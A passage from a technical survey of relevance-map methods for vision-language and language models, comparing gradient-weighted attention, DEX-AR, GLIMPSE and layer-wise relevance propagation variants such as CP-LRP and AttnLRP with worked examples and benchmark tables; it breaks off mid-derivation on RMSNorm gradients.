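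Bousselham and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 fit this reading. The table gives their pixel-removal scores on ImageNet and VQAv2, followed by three measures of overlap with annotated objects in Pascal VOC photographs. Higher scores are better on every measure.

| Method | ImageNet | VQAv2 | Soft overlap | Best-threshold overlap | Relevance inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX-AR | 2.31 | 0.93 | 17.70% | 36.34% | 27.75% |
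| 2021 update rules | 2.06 | 0.93 | 1.60% | 21.01% | 17.10% |
| Grad-CAM | 1.43 | 0.91 | 10.20% | 28.90% | 19.30% |
| Raw attention | 2.17 | 0.88 | 2.00% | 19.10% | 16.00% |

DEX-AR is clearly better than the 2021 rules at outlining objects, but it only ties with them on VQAv2, where the answer depends on the question. The elevenfold gap in soft overlap is misleading because that score penalizes maps with a few bright peaks. If an object covers ten patches and a map gives one of them 1, the other nine 0.05 and everything else 0, the soft overlap is only 14.5%, even though all the relevance is inside the object. The 2021 maps tend to look like this, as did the ones Stan and colleagues used to train FastRM. On the other two overlap measures, DEX-AR leads by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7.

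The head filter seems to help. On Pascal VOC with LLaVA, it raised the log ratio of relevance inside the object to relevance outside it from 1.64 to 3.64. When Bousselham and colleagues weighted the heads by average gradients instead of the largest ones, the log ratio fell to 1.09, below the score without any filter, possibly because averaging favors large objects over small ones.

Removing the heads that attend to text makes the map show image regions even when the text determined the answer. DEX-AR partly guards against this by also comparing the image and text gradients for each answer token as a whole and giving zero weight to tokens that depend more on text. This weight is worth reporting next to the map for any single word.

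### Testing the rule by removing image tokens

The 2021 rule works better in smaller assistants. In *Task-Related Token Compression in Multi-Modal Large Language Models from an Explainability Perspective*, Lei, Gu and colleagues (2025) used it to identify image tokens a model could do without. They applied the unmodified rule to all layers of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and averaged the maps over the response. They then kept the top-ranked half of the image tokens and ran the models again on three image and three video benchmarks.

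They also tried a version that averages the heads' raw attention weights without gradients, much like attention rollout. The table shows how much of its original performance each model kept:

| Model | Gradient-weighted heads | Plain average of heads |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| VILA1.5 | 99.1% | 96.9% |

Gradient weighting helped in all three models. The difference was largest on MMVet, one of the image benchmarks, where Qwen2-VL scored 54.0 with all its tokens, 53.2 with gradient weighting and 49.2 with plain averaging. This result doesn't conflict with the small effect of head weights in GLIMPSE, because plain averaging here uses no gradients, while GLIMPSE's plain average is over gradient-weighted heads.

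Keeping half the tokens is an easy test, and plain averaging also does fairly well on it. Still, if the drift toward early tokens were severe in these models, the rule would have discarded much of the bottom of each image, and performance would probably have fallen further. These models have about half as many layers as Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which may be why the rule still works.

### Are the early layers really noise?

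*SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that early layers can make a map worse. In image classifiers, several attribution methods improved when they ignored the first half of the network. On one large classifier, the 2021 rule did worse than Grad-CAM. Mehri and colleagues found the midpoint by dropping layers one at a time and comparing scores, then used it as a fixed cutoff for every method. A fixed cutoff is safer than choosing a new one for each map, but image classifiers, unlike vision-language assistants, have no question tokens that pick up image information across the layers.

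In an assistant, the early layers can matter a lot because the question tokens take in much of their image information there. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a map from the last 12 layers would start at layer 21, after the cliff layers for ScienceQA and TextVQA. For those tasks, it would show only links that the model doesn't need.

Lei and colleagues' results also suggest that early attention contains useful information. They trained a small convolutional network to predict the relevance map from the language model's first-layer attention alone. When they used its predictions to remove half the image tokens, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL each kept 97.4% of their performance on seven image benchmarks.

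*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* doubled Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the objects, one group of layers at a time, and found that the middle layers were the most sensitive. Doubling it there cut counting accuracy from 33% to 11%, while doubling it in the late layers left accuracy at 33%. The same change barely affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B in any group, so the result may not apply to other models.

Agreement with human attention can't show whether GLIMPSE's preference for late layers removes noise or real evidence. In one VQA-HAT example, the question was what type of tennis court the photograph showed. People looked at the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the clay surface and the lines. The model answered correctly and the surface is good evidence, but the map had a negative NSS. GLIMPSE's developers acknowledge that agreement with people doesn't guarantee a faithful map.

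Every default setting in GLIMPSE's ablation scored best or tied for best on VQA-HAT, which suggests that the developers chose the defaults for their scores. The exact strength of the depth weighting isn't critical, since the weakest setting they tried still had an NSS of 0.883. But if the reason for favoring late layers is agreement with humans, the method will tend to produce maps that people find plausible. Late-layer weighting probably reduces the compounding, but it probably also hides some of the information that the question tokens took from the image.

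### Choosing the layer range without looking at the maps

The range should always end at the last layer. Even when the model has finished reading the image, later layers may still pass image information from the question tokens to position $N$. The only choice is where to start, and we can make it by testing the model directly:

1. Set aside about 100 questions of the kind to be explained. Use only those where replacing the image clearly lowers the probability of the original answer. Fix the target and its scale, because rescaling the target changes how strongly relevance compounds.
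2. For each question, run the model with the same text and an unrelated image of the same size. Then go back to the original image, but at the input to layer $a$, overwrite the vectors at all text positions with those from the other run. Record how much the answer's log-probability falls.
3. Divide this by the fall from replacing the whole image. Start the map at the latest layer where the average ratio is still below a limit set in advance, such as 5%.
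4. Compare this start with the full range by deletion score on the same questions, and include a random order as a baseline. Fix the choice before making any maps for the final evaluation.

Suppose replacing the whole image lowers the answer's log-probability by 4.0, while overwriting only the text positions lowers it by 0.1 at layer 5 (2.5% of the full drop) and by 0.6 at layer 9 (15%). We would start at layer 5 rather than layer 9, because by layer 9 the text positions already hold image information that the answer depends on. Overwriting is a stricter test than cutting links because it leaves the text positions with evidence from the wrong image instead of none.

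For a model like LLaVA-1.5-13B, this procedure would probably choose one of the first few layers, so discarding layers would not be a safe way to stop relevance from compounding. We can instead multiply all the link scores by a constant below 1, chosen by deletion score. This weakens the long routes that cause the drift, but also the routes through the question, so the constant should be no smaller than necessary.

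One test for any remaining drift is to paste the same small photograph near the top of a blank canvas and then near the bottom, and ask the same question each time. If the answer and its probability stay about the same but the photograph gets much more relevance at the top, the map is still biased toward early tokens.

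## Layer-wise relevance propagation: rules for linear layers and attention

Gradient-weighted attention can credit the same information to several tokens. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, avoids this double counting with rules that divide a fixed total, the target logit, among the inputs.

### Conservation

Let $R_i^{\ell}$ be the relevance of value $i$ in layer $\ell$. Conservation means that the total stays the same from layer to layer:

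$$\sum_i R_i^{0} = \sum_i R_i^{1} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{L} = s_c.$$

If the target logit is 16 and an image token has a score of 4, the rules attribute a quarter of the logit to that token. Text tokens also receive scores, so the image scores alone rarely add up to 16.

The rules are also linear in the starting relevance. Multiplying the target by 10 multiplies every score by 10, whereas in gradient-weighted attention the same change gives long routes more relative weight. Propagating $s_{\text{red}} - s_{\text{blue}}$ gives exactly the difference between the maps for $s_{\text{red}}$ and $s_{\text{blue}}$, if we keep the negative values.

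A rule can conserve the total relevance and still divide it incorrectly. For example, a rule that assigned the whole logit to the first token would conserve it perfectly.

### Linear layers and activation functions

A linear layer computes $z_j = \sum_i w_{ij} x_i + b_j$. The epsilon rule gives each input relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij} x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

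For $z = 2x_1 + x_2 + 1$ with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, the inputs contribute 6 and 2 and the bias contributes 1, so $z = 9$. If the output has relevance 4.5, $x_1$ receives 3 and $x_2$ receives 1. The bias absorbs the remaining 0.5, which goes no further back. LRP's developers count this 0.5 as conserved because they treat the bias as another input.

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero and limits the large relevance values that arise when contributions nearly cancel. For example, if two contributions are 5 and −4.9, their sum $z$ is only 0.1, and without $\varepsilon$ an output relevance of 1 would be split into 50 and −49. These still sum to 1, but a map with many such pairs looks like noise.

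An activation function such as ReLU or SiLU has one input and one output, so there is nothing to divide. The identity rule passes the relevance straight through:

$$a = \sigma(z) \quad\Rightarrow\quad R_z = R_a.$$

The identity rule gives a different result from gradient times input. SiLU, the activation function in Vicuna's feed-forward blocks, turns −2 into −0.24, and the identity rule keeps that value. The slope of SiLU at −2 is −0.09, so gradient times input gives (−2) × (−0.09) = 0.18, which has the wrong sign and the wrong size.

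LRP does not always help where the gradient fails, however. In the earlier example of a saturated feed-forward block, $s = 1 - \max(0, 1 - a_1 - a_2)$ with $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, both patches had zero gradients. They also score zero under the epsilon rule, because the ReLU outputs zero and the constant 1, a bias term, receives all the relevance.

### LRP as a modified backward pass

A slightly altered gradient gives the same result as these formulas, as Arras, Puri and colleagues proved in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). Let $g_j$ be the gradient arriving at $z_j$, and define relevance as value times gradient, $R_j = z_j g_j$. For a linear layer the ordinary chain rule gives $g_i = \sum_j w_{ij} g_j$, so

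$$R_i = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, g_j = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij} x_i}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

This is the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$, and the computation on the left contains no division, so it needs no stabilizer. Linear layers can therefore stay as they are.

For an activation function, we replace the slope $\sigma'(z)$ with the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$. At −2, SiLU's ratio is 0.12, and −2 × 0.12 gives back −0.24. A plain two-layer feed-forward block $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, with $z = W_1 x$ and $g$ the gradient arriving at its output, then has

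$$R = x \odot W_1^\top \left( \frac{\sigma(z)}{z} \odot W_2^\top g \right).$$

According to LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, a transformer language model needs such changes only in its activation functions, attention and normalization layers. Users patch the model, run a forward pass, backpropagate from the target logit as usual and multiply the resulting gradient by the input. The same product gives relevance at any layer, so one backward pass can produce maps at the image tokens and at several decoder depths.

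Arras and colleagues compared the speed of their code for this approach with that of the original LXT, which computed relevance explicitly. Their code was 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT-base and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. The recommended version of LXT now uses this approach.

The patches are still specific to particular model classes, so a new architecture needs a new patch. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which attaches the rules to elementary tensor operations instead of modules. One rule per operation then covers every model that uses it. This could suit vision-language assistants, whose encoder and language model usually come from different codebases.

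### Why attention breaks the total

Plain gradient times input counts the product of attention weights and values more than once. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the total relevance at an attention head's inputs differs from the total at its output by twice the covariance between the matching scores and the values, multiplied by the gradient. The final map therefore overweights some heads and underweights others.

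For example, suppose one position attends to two tokens with attention weights (0.8, 0.2) and single-number values (1, 4). The output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, and its relevance is also 1.6. The scores before the softmax are (ln 4, 0), or about (1.39, 0). Gradient times input assigns 0.8 to each value, which already accounts for the full 1.6. It also assigns −0.67 to the query and −0.67 to the keys, so the total falls to 0.27.

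### CP-LRP: everything to the values

Ali and colleagues restored the total by treating the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes a linear layer with the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ as its coefficients, and the epsilon rule applies:

$$R(v_j) = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_{ij} v_j}{o_i}\, R(o_i), \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

separately for each component of the value vectors. In the small case, each value receives 0.8, and the queries and keys receive nothing. In code, the method consists of detaching the attention weights and the normalization factor from the gradient computation. Later papers call it CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

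CP-LRP handles indirect routes well. In the earlier example, information from the bus patch reached the last position only through the word "bus", and gradient-weighted attention gave the word twice as much relevance as the patch. CP-LRP assigns the whole logit of 0.5 to the patch and none to the word, because it tracks which component of the word's vector the last position used.

The cost is that CP-LRP, like the link scores in gradient-weighted attention, leaves out how a patch's key draws attention to that patch.

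CP-LRP scores can also be used to test the code. Arras and colleagues point out that LRP scores sum to the logit only if the model has no biases. Vicuna's linear layers have none, so in 32-bit precision the CP-LRP scores for the whole input sequence, text included, should add up to the target logit. A large gap means some operation is missing its rule.

### AttnLRP: an equal split, then the softmax

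*AttnLRP* divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. Its justification comes from Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for sharing a joint result: setting either factor to zero destroys the whole product, so neither deserves more credit than the other. For attention this gives

$$R(\alpha_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{\alpha_{ij} v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}}\, R(o_{ip}), \qquad R(v_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_{ij} v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}}\, R(o_{ip}),$$

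where $p$ runs over the components of the value vector and we leave out $\varepsilon$. In the small case, each value and each weight receives 0.4, and the total is still 1.6.

The same rule covers the gate in Vicuna's feed-forward blocks. There, both halves return to the same token, so no relevance moves between positions.

The weights' share next has to pass through the softmax. For a position with scores $z_j$ and attention weights $\alpha_j$, the rule is

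$$R(z_j) = z_j \left( R(\alpha_j) - \alpha_j \sum_k R(\alpha_k) \right).$$

With $R(\alpha) = (0.4, 0.4)$, the first score receives 1.39 × (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.8) = −0.33, and the second receives 0 × (0.4 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 0. The first relevance is negative because a higher first score would shift attention from the value 4 to the value 1, lowering the output. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so the equal split gives half of the score's relevance to the query and half to the key.

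Adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights at (0.8, 0.2) and the output at 1.6. But the first score now receives 2.39 × (−0.24) = −0.57, and the second receives 1 × 0.24 = 0.24.

| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP, scores (1.39, 0) | AttnLRP, scores (2.39, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token's value | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second token's value | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| First token's key | 0 | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| Second token's key | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
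| Query | 0 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

With the original scores, the second token has 1.7 times the relevance of the first (0.40 against 0.23). After the shift, the ratio is 4.6 (0.52 against 0.11), although the attention head's output is unchanged. A component that all the keys share can produce such a shift, so part of an AttnLRP map may reflect a quantity that had no influence on the answer.

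The sums also show that the softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance among the inputs, since it received 0.8 and passed on −0.33. Arras and colleagues note that the rule is gradient times input for the softmax. AttnLRP argues that something like a built-in bias in the softmax absorbs the difference, because the softmax outputs equal weights of $1/N$ for $N$ tokens even when every score is zero.

The alternatives that enforce strict conservation are worse. For example, the identity rule would give the second score a relevance of 0.4, but that score is 0, so the next step would have to divide 0.4 by zero. On a LLaMA 2 example, AttnLRP reports relevances as large as $10^{15}$ for the identity rule and for spreading the bias evenly, while the values for both AttnLRP and CP-LRP are between −4 and 4.

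Sending relevance through the attention weights captures part of how the tokens affect the output. If we block attention to the first token, all the attention goes to the second and the output rises from 1.6 to 4. If we block the second, the output falls to 1. The second token therefore raised the output and the first lowered it. AttnLRP at least ranks the second token higher, while CP-LRP scores them equally.

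Because of the equal split, each extra attention step halves the relevance that AttnLRP sends along the value path. In the bus example, AttnLRP sends 0.25 to the word's value vector in the second layer and 0.125 to the patch's value vector in the first. A patch that made the same contribution directly would receive 0.25 through its value vector. The keys may raise or lower these amounts, but AttnLRP may still understate image information that travels through the question, though halving usually reduces relevance much less than the link scores in gradient-weighted attention do.

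### The 2024 results on language models

AttnLRP's first tests of these attention rules on large models used text only. The researchers removed tokens from LLaMA 2-7B's input, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking of the tokens by relevance. The model classified 4,000 IMDB film reviews as positive or negative and predicted the next word for 4,000 Wikipedia passages.

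For Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL, the questions came from SQuAD v2, in which annotators marked the answer within a passage. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the most relevant token fell inside the marked answer. The numbers in brackets give the overlap between the positive relevance and the answer.

| Method | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD | Flan-T5, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
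| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |

Gradient-weighted rollout, the paper's name for Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method, beat CP-LRP on Wikipedia and matched AttnLRP's accuracy on Flan-T5, but background noise lowered its overlap scores. AttnLRP was first or tied for first in every column except overlap on Mixtral, where AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time, scored 0.83.

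AttnLRP is 3 percentage points more accurate than CP-LRP on Flan-T5, which uses only standard attention layers, and 46 points more accurate on Mixtral, which also has feed-forward layers with multiplicative weighting and a softmax that routes tokens to separate expert networks. AttnLRP's developers attribute the Mixtral gap to these extra components. If they are right, much of the advantage on Mixtral comes from the rules outside attention and may not carry over to an assistant without expert routing.

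### Relevance for positions

Both methods assign relevance to the tokens' content but not to their positional encodings. In *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025), Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues argue that this discards evidence. They built a toy model in which attention depends only on position, and the standard rules gave every token a score of zero. Their co-authors include Hila Chefer and Lior Wolf, who also developed gradient-weighted attention.

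Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a token together with its position. Some models add a learned position vector $P_i$ to the token's vector $E_i$ at the input. The epsilon rule can divide the relevance of that sum, component by component:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R(P_i + E_i).$$

LLaMA and Qwen use rotary encoding instead, which rotates every query and key by an angle that depends on its position. This happens in each layer, so PA-LRP collects a separate position score in each. The rotation receives half of the relevance of the rotated query $\tilde q_i$ and half of that of the rotated key $\tilde k_i$:

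$$R(\text{rotation}_i) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde k_i).$$

The final score for a token adds the positive parts of its content relevance and of its position relevance in all layers.

Bakish and colleagues tested the method by perturbing the input. For one version of the test, the table lists the area under the activation curve (higher is better), followed by the area under the squared error (lower is better).

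| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position relevance only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | 0.779 / 7.63 | 0.771 / 6.79 | 0.796 / 6.52 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | 0.365 / 66.4 | 0.374 / 61.0 | 0.377 / 61.3 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next word | 0.559 / 41.7 | 0.557 / 40.5 | 0.562 / 40.5 |

The improvements are consistent but mostly small. The paper also reports a 51% lower error on the much smaller TinyLLaMA, but according to its table, that reduction came from using position relevance alone, and the full method lowered the error by 39%.

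Position relevance alone gives strong results, which Bakish and colleagues take as evidence that positions matter. But with rotary encoding, this relevance comes from the queries and keys, which also depend on the tokens' content, so the results may partly show that it helps to keep relevance from the attention scores in every layer. Keeping only positive values in separate layer scores also seems essential. Without that step, the first score for LLaMA 2 dropped to 0.759, below plain AttnLRP. Because the step discards negative relevance, the finished map no longer conserves the logit, even though the paper proves that the rules do.

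Combining content and position in one score can also make an image's relevance map hard to interpret. A patch may score high because of what it contains or because of where it is, which matters for a question like "What is to the left of the bus?" Separate maps for content and position would distinguish the two.

### The leave-one-out criticism

A direct way to measure a token's importance is to remove it and record how far the output falls:

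$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

This leave-one-out score depends only on what the model computes, but it needs a separate forward pass for every token. LRP takes less compute and could replace it if the two agreed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do and identifies two sources of disagreement.

The scores from an equal split depend on the order of multiplication. Take $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with values 2, 3 and 4, so $y = 24$. A model that computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1 x_2$, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. A model that computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ gives scores of 12, 6 and 6. The two models compute the same function, and setting any one factor to zero lowers the output by 24 in both.

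To check this in a trained network, the researchers built two versions of a small attention model without a softmax. The versions had the same weights but multiplied the matrices in a different order. Both recognized handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but only 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out.

AttnLRP partly solves the multiplication problem. Its rule for a product of $N$ factors gives each factor $1/N$ of the relevance, so treating the three numbers as one product would give 8 each. In ordinary attention, the softmax between the two matrix multiplications also prevents reordering them. But shifting both scores by 1 in the small case above exposed the same kind of flaw in ordinary softmax attention.

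The second source of disagreement is the softmax rule, which uses the slope at the current scores and can miss the effect of removing a token entirely. To isolate the rule's effect, You et al. compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT, a 12-layer language model, using two sets of film reviews. The table shows the correlation with leave-one-out and the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first. Higher is better for both.

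| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out on the short SST reviews, but there is almost no difference on IMDB. When the researchers switched off the softmax rule in only some layers, the benefit came mainly from the middle and later layers.

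The last row weakens the case for using leave-one-out as the standard. On IMDB, leave-one-out was less than half as good as either LRP method at ranking tokens for removal, probably because text is redundant. If a review says "awful" twice, removing either one changes little, so both seem unimportant. Image patches are at least as redundant, since neighboring patches often show parts of the same object. Low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence against an image map. The dependence on the order of multiplication and on constant shifts is a more serious problem, because changing the benchmark doesn't remove it.

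### A test with a known answer

Arras and colleagues chose subject-verb agreement as their task. The subject determines which verb form the model should use, so a good map should highlight it. They took about 29,000 sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". For each sentence that the model got right, they explained the difference between the logits for the singular and plural verb forms.

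They compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which they call LRP, and with ALTI-Logit, which also divides the logit but doesn't trace it back through the feed-forward blocks. The table gives the share of positive relevance on the subject.

| Model | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.260 | 0.208 | – |
| GPT-2 small | 0.318 | 0.367 | 0.342 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.351 | 0.407 | 0.402 |
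| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.387 | 0.221 | 0.288 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.364 | 0.241 | 0.266 |

AttnLRP was clearly the best method on Llama 3, but both rivals beat it on GPT-2. Two other measures, based on how highly the subject ranked, showed the same pattern, except that ALTI-Logit came first on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes with the model family. Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on AttnLRP, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain its unfavorable result on GPT-2.

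LXT's tutorial cites this result from Arras and colleagues and offers CP-LRP as an option for GPT-2. On BERT, AttnLRP did better in this test, while CP-LRP did better in the comparison with leave-one-out. Which method works better seems to depend on the model, the task and the measure. For LLaVA-1.5, the Llama results are the closest guide, but the sentences in this test averaged only about 11 tokens, far shorter than an input with an image.

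Switching between the two softmax rules takes little code, so it makes sense to compute both maps. If they highlight the same patches, the choice of rule isn't responsible for the result. If they differ, removing the disputed patches is a better test than picking the more plausible-looking map.

### The first-token problem in Qwen 3

LXT's list of supported models marks Qwen 3 as experimental, with the warning "Attribution skewed toward first token", but doesn't give a cause. The fault matters for assistants such as Qwen3-VL, which build on this family of language models.

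The softmax rule may contribute. In many language models, the first token receives a lot of attention but has a value vector near zero. Suppose it has weight 0.9 and value 0, while a later token has weight 0.1 and value 4. The output is 0.4, all of it from the later token. With scores (ln 9, 0), AttnLRP gives the later token 0.20 and the first token's key −0.20. The negative score has some basis, because blocking attention to the first token would raise the output to 4. But over many heads and layers, such scores could add up to more than any image patch's score.

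CP-LRP would give the first token zero relevance in this head, but it doesn't always avoid the problem. In the AttnLRP paper's example of LLaMA 2 answering a question about the height of a climb on Mount Everest, CP-LRP assigned strong relevance to the start-of-text token, while AttnLRP assigned the most to the correct number.

The skew is easy to overlook in an image map because cropping the scores to the image positions removes the first token, and rescaling then hides how faint the rest of the map is. Before cropping, we should record the first position's share of the total absolute relevance. If that share is most of the total, the remaining image scores may be small differences between large numbers, and we should test their order by deletion before relying on it.

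## What each method does at residual connections and normalization layers

A backward pass from the target logit to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B goes through 64 residual additions and 65 normalization layers. The three families of methods handle the additions differently. At the normalization layers, plain gradient times input loses almost all its relevance, and LRP needs a special rule to keep it.

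### Dividing relevance at an addition

A residual connection adds a block's output $f$ to its input $h$. The sum changes one for one with each, so a plain gradient passes back unchanged to both branches, whatever the magnitudes of $f$ and $h$. Grad-CAM uses this gradient as it is.

Suppose one entry of the old vector is 2, the block adds −1.5, and the sum of 0.5 has relevance 1. Relevance is value times gradient, so the gradient is 1/0.5 = 2 on both branches. LRP divides the relevance in proportion to what each branch contributed:

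$$R_{\text{old}} = \frac{2}{0.5} \times 1 = 4, \qquad R_{\text{block}} = \frac{-1.5}{0.5} \times 1 = -3.$$

Gradient times input gives the same two numbers, so LRP needs no special code here.

Gradient-weighted attention instead adds an identity matrix, which gives the old vector a weight of 1. If the block is an attention block, its link score is −3, which the method sets to zero. If we swap the two values, LRP gives the old vector −3 and the block 4. The identity matrix still gives the old vector 1, even though that vector now counts against the answer.

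### When large values cancel

LRP's scores of 4 and −3 are reasonable, because without the block's output the entry would be 2 instead of 0.5, four times as large. But their absolute values add up to 7, and the amplification can compound. If five attention blocks in a row cancel like this, the vector entering the first block gets a score of 1,024, and the tokens that the blocks read share −1,023. The total is still 1, but a small relative error in either number can exceed that total. Amplification this large requires the vector to shrink fourfold at each block, from 512 to 0.5 over all five, so most additions will amplify the scores far less.

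In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf give a more extreme example, in which the branches hold $e^a$ and $1 - e^a$. With $a = 10$ and relevance 1, the scores are about 22,026 and −22,025. They fix this by dividing the incoming relevance between the branches in proportion to the absolute values of their scores. In the small example, 4 and −3 become 4/7 and 3/7, or 0.57 and 0.43. The scores stay bounded, but the block that counted against the answer now appears to support it.

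LRP's usual stabilizer, $\varepsilon$, keeps the signs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the scores are 3.33 and −2.5, and the stabilizer absorbs the missing 0.17. *AttnLRP* uses an $\varepsilon$ much smaller than the output, so it barely changes the scores in a case like this one.

Near-total cancellation does occur in language models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces very large activations that appear in a few channels for a few tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 creates them, and the feed-forward block of layer 31 adds values of similar size and opposite sign. The blocks in between typically contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to these channels.

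A feed-forward block reads and writes at one position, so here the two huge scores cancel at the same token. An attention block would send one of them to other tokens, where it would appear on the map. With either block, code that stores scores of 1,000 and −999 in bfloat16 loses the difference of 1, because 999 rounds to 1,000. LRP code that modifies the gradient and multiplies by the input only at the end avoids storing these intermediate scores.

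### What the branch sizes suggest about the identity matrix

Attention rollout gives the old vector and the attention output equal weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the real proportions in BERT and RoBERTa. They split each attention block's output, after the residual connection and LayerNorm, into a part from the token itself and a part from other tokens, then compared the lengths of the two vectors:

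$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{from other tokens} \rVert}{\lVert \text{from other tokens} \rVert + \lVert \text{from token } i \rVert}.$$

The average was 18.8% in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base, whereas rollout's equal weighting implies about 48%. Individual values ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base, so no constant would fit every token and layer.

Length is an imperfect measure of contribution because it ignores direction, and a few large channels can dominate it. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore measure how close each token's part $T_i(x_j)$ comes to the block's output $y_i$. Their method, ALTI, computes

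$$c_{ij} \propto \max\!\big(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The scores for each output are then rescaled to sum to 1. ALTI beat rollout and several gradient methods in word-removal tests on three text encoders.

These are the results for the example of 2 and −1.5:

| Method | Old vector | Block output |
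|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input, LRP | 4 | −3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 1 | 0 |
| Share by length | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| ALTI, before rescaling | 0 | 0 |

ALTI gives two zeros because both parts are farther from 0.5 than 0.5 is from zero. Real vectors have thousands of entries, so this should rarely happen, but it shows that ALTI doesn't give a useful result when two parts cancel.

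Even a rough identity term is better than none. In *GlobEnc* (2022), adding a fixed residual share to a length-based method improved its results on every dataset, and using the measured share improved them further.

It is harder to say whether the identity in gradient-weighted attention is too large or too small, because rescaling the target changes the link scores but not the identity. We therefore can't use the measurements in BERT to choose a replacement for the identity, but they suggest that a fixed value is wrong for many tokens.

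A branch with a small output can also carry all the evidence from the image. Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, measured how much each block changes the directions and spread of the vectors in the residual stream, on a scale from 0 to 2. Across 15 vision-language models, attention blocks averaged 0.06 and feed-forward blocks 0.21. But information from the image can reach the answer position only through attention, so weighting attention by the size of its output could hide the evidence the map is supposed to show.

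### Why gradients lose their total at a normalization layer

Doubling a vector doesn't change its RMSNorm, apart from the tiny constant $\epsilon$. The effects of increasing all the entries in proportion must therefore cancel:

$$\sum_k x_k \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_k} = 0.$$

Take $x = (3, 4)$ with $\gamma = 1$. The root mean square is $r = 3.54$, and the first output is $y_1 = 3/3.54 = 0.849$. Its derivatives are

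$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac{1}{r} - \frac{x_1^2}{2r^3} = 0.181, \qquad \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_2} = -\frac{x_1 x_2}{2r^3} = -0.136.$$

Multiplying by 3 and 4 gives attributions of +0.543 and −0.543, which sum to zero although the output is 0.849.

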